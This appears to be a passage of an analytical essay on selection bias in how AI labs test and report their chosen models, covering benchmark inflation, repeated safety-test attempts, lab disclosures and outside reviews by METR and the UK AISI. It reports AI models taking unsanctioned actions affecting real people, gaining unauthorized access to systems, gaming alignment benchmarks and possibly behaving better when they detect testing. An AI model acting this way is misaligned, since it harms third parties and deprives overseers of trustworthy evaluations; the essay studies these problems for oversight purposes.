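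Choosing the model with the best score on a large test adds little bias, which helps to explain these results. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the score of a model with 75 percent accuracy has a standard error of only 0.19 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would score 0.6 points too high on average, far less than the fall that Recht and colleagues observed. The bias is smaller still when models make the same mistakes or differ widely in accuracy.

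The older studies are only partly reassuring about language models. The 14 tests that Xu and colleagues examined have between 50 and 988 tasks, and the leading models often have similar scores. Both conditions increase selection bias. The older studies also provide little evidence about leaked questions, which are a greater risk for models trained on large amounts of text from the internet.

### Adding up the gains from many changes

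Selection bias can accumulate when an organization makes many small choices. Internet companies often launch the features that did well in randomized tests, then add up the measured gains to estimate their total effect. Each measured gain is too high on average, so the total is too.

Suppose a company tests 100 features, each of which truly raises sales by 0.1 percent. The noise in each test is also 0.1 percent, and the company launches a feature if it measures a gain of more than 0.2 percent. About 16 features pass. Their measured gains add up to 4.0 percent, but their true gains add up to only 1.6 percent. The total overstatement grows with every launch.

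At Airbnb, Lee and Shen (2018) developed a way to estimate the bias in such totals. If the company launches a feature only when its measured gain exceeds a threshold, each tested feature adds this much to the expected overstatement:

bias = noise × height of the standard bell curve at (threshold − true gain) / noise

In the example, the height is 0.242, so each test adds 0.024 percent and 100 tests add 2.4 percent. But the company doesn't know the true gains and has to estimate them. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, uses shrinkage instead, based on the company's beliefs about how features usually perform. Gelman recommended a similar approach in a post about Airbnb's work, *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*.

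An AI lab can make the same mistake if it adopts every training change that raised a test score and expects the next model to improve by the sum of the measured gains. It can avoid this by training one model with all the changes and one with none, then comparing them on new questions. The comparison also shows whether the changes work well together.

### Repeated attempts at a safety test

Selection can also weaken the evidence from a safety test. If a model fails, the lab may retrain or replace it and test again until one passes. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and a model's true score is 87, so it can pass only if errors add at least 3 points. If retraining doesn't fix the problem and every new candidate also has a true score of 87, the chance that at least one passes is:

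chance of a pass = 1 − (1 − chance of passing once)^attempts

The table shows how this chance depends on the noise of the test and the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Noise of 1 point | Noise of 2 points | Noise of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 29% | 72% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 50% | 92% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 75% | 99% |

With noise of 1 point, a pass is still informative after 20 attempts, but with 4 points, a lab that keeps trying will almost certainly get an unsafe model through. These figures assume independent errors. If the lab reuses the same questions, part of the error repeats, so extra attempts usually raise the chance of passing an unsafe model by less.

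An outsider who sees only the final pass should trust it less if the lab could keep testing candidates until one passed. Suppose the outsider initially thinks it equally likely that all the lab's candidates have a true score of 87, which is unsafe, or that all have a true score of 93, which is safe. With noise of 2 points, a pass on the only attempt raises the probability that the model is safe from 50 to 93 percent. If the lab could have made up to 10 attempts, a pass raises it to only 67 percent, and with up to 20 attempts, to 57 percent. The number of failures matters even more. If nine candidates failed before the tenth passed, the model is almost certainly unsafe.

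The conclusion changes if retraining produces genuinely different candidates. If each candidate has an independent 50 percent chance of being safe, one that passes is 93 percent likely to be safe, whether it was the first tried or the tenth. But a long run of failures suggests that safe candidates are rare. If only 1 in 20 is safe, the probability after a pass drops to 42 percent.

Retraining can also inflate the score even if the test has no noise. A model trained on the questions it failed may learn to handle those questions without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

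A final test with new questions can restore much of the lost evidence. In the case with noise of 2 points and up to 10 attempts by similar candidates, passing such a test raises the probability of safety from 67 to 97 percent. This works only if the lab runs the final test once and accepts the result. If the lab retrains the model after a failure and repeats the final test, selection bias returns.

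## What AI labs disclose and correct when they test their own chosen models

To allow for selection bias in a published score, a reader needs to know how many candidate models the lab compared, how noisy the test was, whether the lab used the test to train or choose the model, and whether it has already adjusted the score. AI labs publish long documents about their tests but only partly disclose this information.

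### What the documents disclose

A system card, or model card, reports a company's tests of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers a single model that Anthropic offers with stricter safeguards as Fable and looser ones as Mythos. Anthropic says it takes snapshots at various points during training and reports results from the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. The choice of snapshot biases the scores if Anthropic picked the final one from several because it scored well, but not if "final" just means the last one taken.

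OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. In the change log, the company says it has clarified which alignment tests (checks of whether a model behaves as intended) it built after training. It also explains how its honeypot test, which tempts a model to misbehave, relates to training, and adds that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

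| Needed for a correction | What the companies disclose | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | Anthropic takes snapshots during training and mostly reports on the final ones | No, because it gives no number where it explains this |
| Tests used in training or selection | OpenAI identifies alignment tests it built after training | Partly, because it could still have used them to choose a version |
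| Held-out test | OpenAI's later tests may qualify, as may Anthropic's outside tests | Only if the results did not affect which version the company released |
| Error bars | Anthropic compares the factual accuracy of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 using error bars | Partly, because a correction also needs the spread among the candidates |
| Adjustment for selection | Anthropic mentions none in its summary of results | No |

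Google DeepMind and Meta have released newer models since the documents discussed here were published. Google DeepMind says in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that it may update its cards with new evaluations as a model changes. In its safety report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, it calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because it has little historical data. This warning is useful, but it concerns the harm the model might do, not the noise in its test scores.

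*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines documents from all four companies, including Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model. It argues that outside readers should be able to trace a company's reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, they have only a summary of the company's judgment.

Labs also choose among settings. In the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrects the effort level at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, from "max" to "high". Anthropic had evidently compared several levels, so a reader who looks only at the best one sees a selected score.

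The choice of which tests to publish can have the same effect. Anthropic gave METR, an evaluation group, scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1 and other models, while the capabilities chapter of the model's card covers about three dozen tests. A company may leave tests out for innocent reasons, such as age or poor quality. But if a new model were exactly as good as the old one, it would still win by more than two standard errors on about five of 212 benchmarks by chance. A company that published only those five would appear to have made progress.

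Individual successes are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements from pre-release testing, including two solved problems in black hole physics and three working electronic devices. The introduction does not state how many problems the company tried, so a reader can't estimate how likely the model is to succeed on the next one.

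Selection bias matters least for models that get almost everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. On a test with 100 questions, the noise in a score is 4.5 points at an accuracy of 72 percent but only 1.4 points at 98 percent, and luck can add at most 2 points to a true score of 98. However, a test this easy can no longer separate the best candidates.

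### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. METR reviewed the February 2026 report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect changes that METR had already considered in an updated review. An outside reviewer can therefore prompt a lab to correct its argument, though this correction did not concern selection bias.

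METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's next report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

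That doubt greatly reduces the value of a reassuring result. Suppose a set of tests finds low risk 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, and 70 percent of the time when it is high. A reader who starts by thinking low and high risk equally likely should put the probability of low risk at only 58 percent after seeing a low-risk result. Removing selection bias from the scores would not help much, because the tests barely distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

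Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. It has since given METR more access. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and that it can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

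With more access, METR found that what Anthropic had written privately differed from what it had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report said AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Privately, Anthropic estimated a speedup of just below two times and thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

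In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. A company that settles each borderline case in its own favor will understate risk on average, even if every measurement is unbiased.

Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers.

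Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. He also thinks METR has too few staff and too little authority, since Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR has criticized Anthropic, which suggests it doesn't simply approve what it reads, but this doesn't address Gyges's point about authority.

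### Tests that outsiders run themselves

METR (2026) based its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including the 212 benchmark scores. Any selection bias in those scores would have carried over into the part of the assessment that relied on them. METR added a small number of its own tests over 10 business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the model did too well for METR to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

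The clearest conflict between a lab's own tests and an outsider's involves Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior, similar to that of an earlier model. AISI then asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

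That is 21 percent of the runs. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate is probably between 11 and 35 percent. The two assessments measured different things, since in AISI's the model had internet access and lacked the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic gives its general-release models. A selection bias of a percentage point or two can't explain the difference in results. More likely, Anthropic's assessment had not covered enough situations of this kind, or the model behaved differently in them.

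In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic made this correction in response to bad results, like an acquirer that lowers its bids after investors react poorly. The change doesn't show that the company now discounts favorable results in advance.

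### What an outside test removes

An outside test of a model the lab has already chosen avoids selection bias only if the tester's errors are independent of the lab's. Benchmarking firms such as Artificial Analysis test many companies' models, but when they rerun a public test that the lab used to choose its model, they reuse the same questions, so their errors are not independent of the lab's.

In the earlier example with 20 checkpoints, the published score was 3.34 points too high. Suppose again that the noise from the choice of questions is half as large as the noise from varying answers, and so accounts for one-fifth of the total noise variance. A rerun on the same questions would remove 2.67 of the 3.34 points, and only new questions would remove the other 0.67. Even then, the lab could bring the bias back by having the outsider test several versions and releasing the one that did best.

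If a lab trains a model to do well on a test, the model's score also rises on new questions of the same kind, so writing such questions doesn't solve the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether labs' training simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks. OpenAI lists the tests it built after training, which helps a little, but a new test can still closely resemble the training material.

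Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation and notes that it may be more common than Anthropic believes. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI tested them. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models were better trained or realized they were being tested. If the models did realize this, even a secret test that an outsider runs only once will give too favorable a result.

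The choice of test requests can also bias comparisons between an old and a new model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, which come from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. If testers had chosen those requests because Sol handled them badly, the requests would target Sol's particular weaknesses and the comparison would favor Astra. A fair comparison needs requests chosen without regard to either model's answers.

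### The available corrections and their costs

| Correction | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh held-out test | Removes bias from the choice of model and from leaked questions | Experts have to write new questions, and a test is only fresh once |
| Retesting the winner on the same questions | Removes the part of the bias that comes from varying answers | Computing time |
| Reporting all candidates | Lets readers estimate the bias | The lab reveals more about how it develops models |
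| Shrinkage | Lowers the winning score to a realistic level | The lab needs a reliable average and spread, and its score looks worse than its rivals' |
| Forecasts recorded before release | Show over time whether the lab corrects enough | The lab's mistakes become public |

A lab that can't afford new questions can choose a checkpoint using half of its existing ones and score it on the other half. In the example with 20 checkpoints, choosing on half the questions raises the noise from 2 to 2.83 points, so the lab picks a checkpoint 0.62 points above average instead of 0.84. It loses about 0.2 points of quality but removes a bias of more than 3 points from its published score, though that score is noisier because it uses fewer questions.

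A more precise estimate requires a larger test. For a model with 72 percent accuracy, a fresh test needs about 2,000 questions to get a standard error of 1 point. That is practical for short questions that a computer can mark, but not for software projects that take many hours to run and check.

Reporting all candidates would allow readers to do the shrinkage themselves. They need only the candidates' scores and the noise of the test:

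weight = 1 − noise variance / variance of the candidates' scores

In the example with 20 checkpoints, the weight is 0.2, which lowers the winner's score from 74.2 to 70.8. A lab could publish the number of candidates and the average and spread of their scores, which would reveal much less about its methods than describing the candidates.

A lab can test whether it corrects for selection bias by recording the score it expects its model to get before an outsider runs a new test, then comparing the two. If its forecasts are 1 point too high on average and typically miss by 2 points, the bias should be detectable after about 16 independent tests, which a large lab could complete in one or two releases.

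Labs can also record in advance which result would change their decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's scores on biological risk keep rising, but the company hasn't made clear what higher score would cross its next threshold. He agrees with most of the company's decisions, including this one. But if a company decides what counts as dangerous only after seeing the score, outsiders can't check whether it has changed its standard.

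None of these corrections works well for rare and serious failures. If Mythos 5 had completed all 43 of AISI's runs without incident, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 7 percent. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, AISI would have needed about 3,000 clean runs.

### How labs' incentives differ from other organizations'

| | When results arrive | Who pays for an overestimate | Independent test before the decision |
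|---|---|---|---|
| Oil bidder | Often after 5 to 10 years | The bidder | None |
| Acquirer | After years, mixed with other results | Its shareholders | None |
| Drug developer | At the end of Phase III | Mostly the developer | Regulators require one |
| AI lab: capability | Within weeks of release | Customers, then the lab | Voluntary |
| AI lab: safety | Perhaps not until harm occurs | Mostly other people | Mostly by agreement with the lab |

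An oil company that overestimates a tract's value loses money, so it gains from correcting its estimates as soon as it understands selection bias. An AI lab also needs accurate estimates to decide which version to release, but the score it publishes is partly an advertisement, and a score that is too high may win customers. A lab could therefore correct for selection bias internally and still publish the raw score, so public documents alone can't show whether it has learned to correct for the bias.

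AI labs get fast feedback on capabilities because customers soon find out whether a model can do their work, but feedback on safety can be slow even when the evidence is already in the company's files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real systems. One happened in January 2026, but an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the records that contained it. Anthropic found it in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and then searched about 481 million.

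Another gap lasted 11 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its bioweapon filters on conversations with contractors. Such a gap matters even if nobody is harmed, but customers then have no reason to notice it.

### Whether outside pressure will force labs to correct

Pressure has already changed some of what labs do. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after recent incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside companies in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a leading company can raise standards across the industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly, which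 he calls a "race to the top". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei lists costly steps that Anthropic has taken, such as its strict biological safeguards and its support for a Californian safety law.

Large buyers can also test a model on their own work, which the lab has never seen and so could not have used to choose the model. These tests are probably the strongest pressure on capability claims, but they protect the buyer without requiring the lab to correct anything.

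Regulators could examine claims that buyers can't check. Anthropic says in its September system card that it uses outside evaluators as part of its framework for complying with AI rules in California and the European Union, and that their findings influence its decisions about launching a model. If companies expect to defend a safety claim to a regulator, they have a reason to keep records of failed tests and rejected versions.

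Regulation seems less likely to change how labs report benchmark scores. A raw score accurately states how a model did on a test, so a regulator would have to argue that the lab misled customers by not disclosing how many candidates it chose from.

Competition can also discourage labs from correcting their scores. The leaders of public rankings are often less than a point apart, so a lab that lowered its score by a point to allow for selection could lose first place to a rival that did not, just as the careful oil company wins no leases. If all labs inflated their scores equally, the ranking would not change, but the bias grows with the number of versions a lab tries. In the earlier example, a lab that picks the best of 100 checkpoints overstates its score by 2.4 points more than one that picks the best of five.

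Labs have also published less when they were in a hurry. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite promises to governments to be open about its models' capabilities and limitations. When the card appeared, one expert called it meager. Fortune added that Meta's card for Llama 4 was similarly short, and that OpenAI was not releasing a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. Disclosure varied widely that year. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with a high level of detail on biological and chemical tests and Google with a moderate level, and found that DeepSeek had reported none.

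Even Anthropic has weakened its commitments in one respect. Mowshowitz relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the company's newer safety policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a promise, a lab that corrects its safety results downward can still release the model. This makes it easier for the lab to be honest about the results, but it also makes the correction less useful to the public.

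Drug companies face a stricter rule, since they can't sell a drug until a new trial confirms that it works. Under a comparable rule for AI, an outside body would run a single final safety test on the chosen model and could stop its release. METR can now look at far more of Anthropic's evidence than it could in the summer, but Anthropic still decides what to release.
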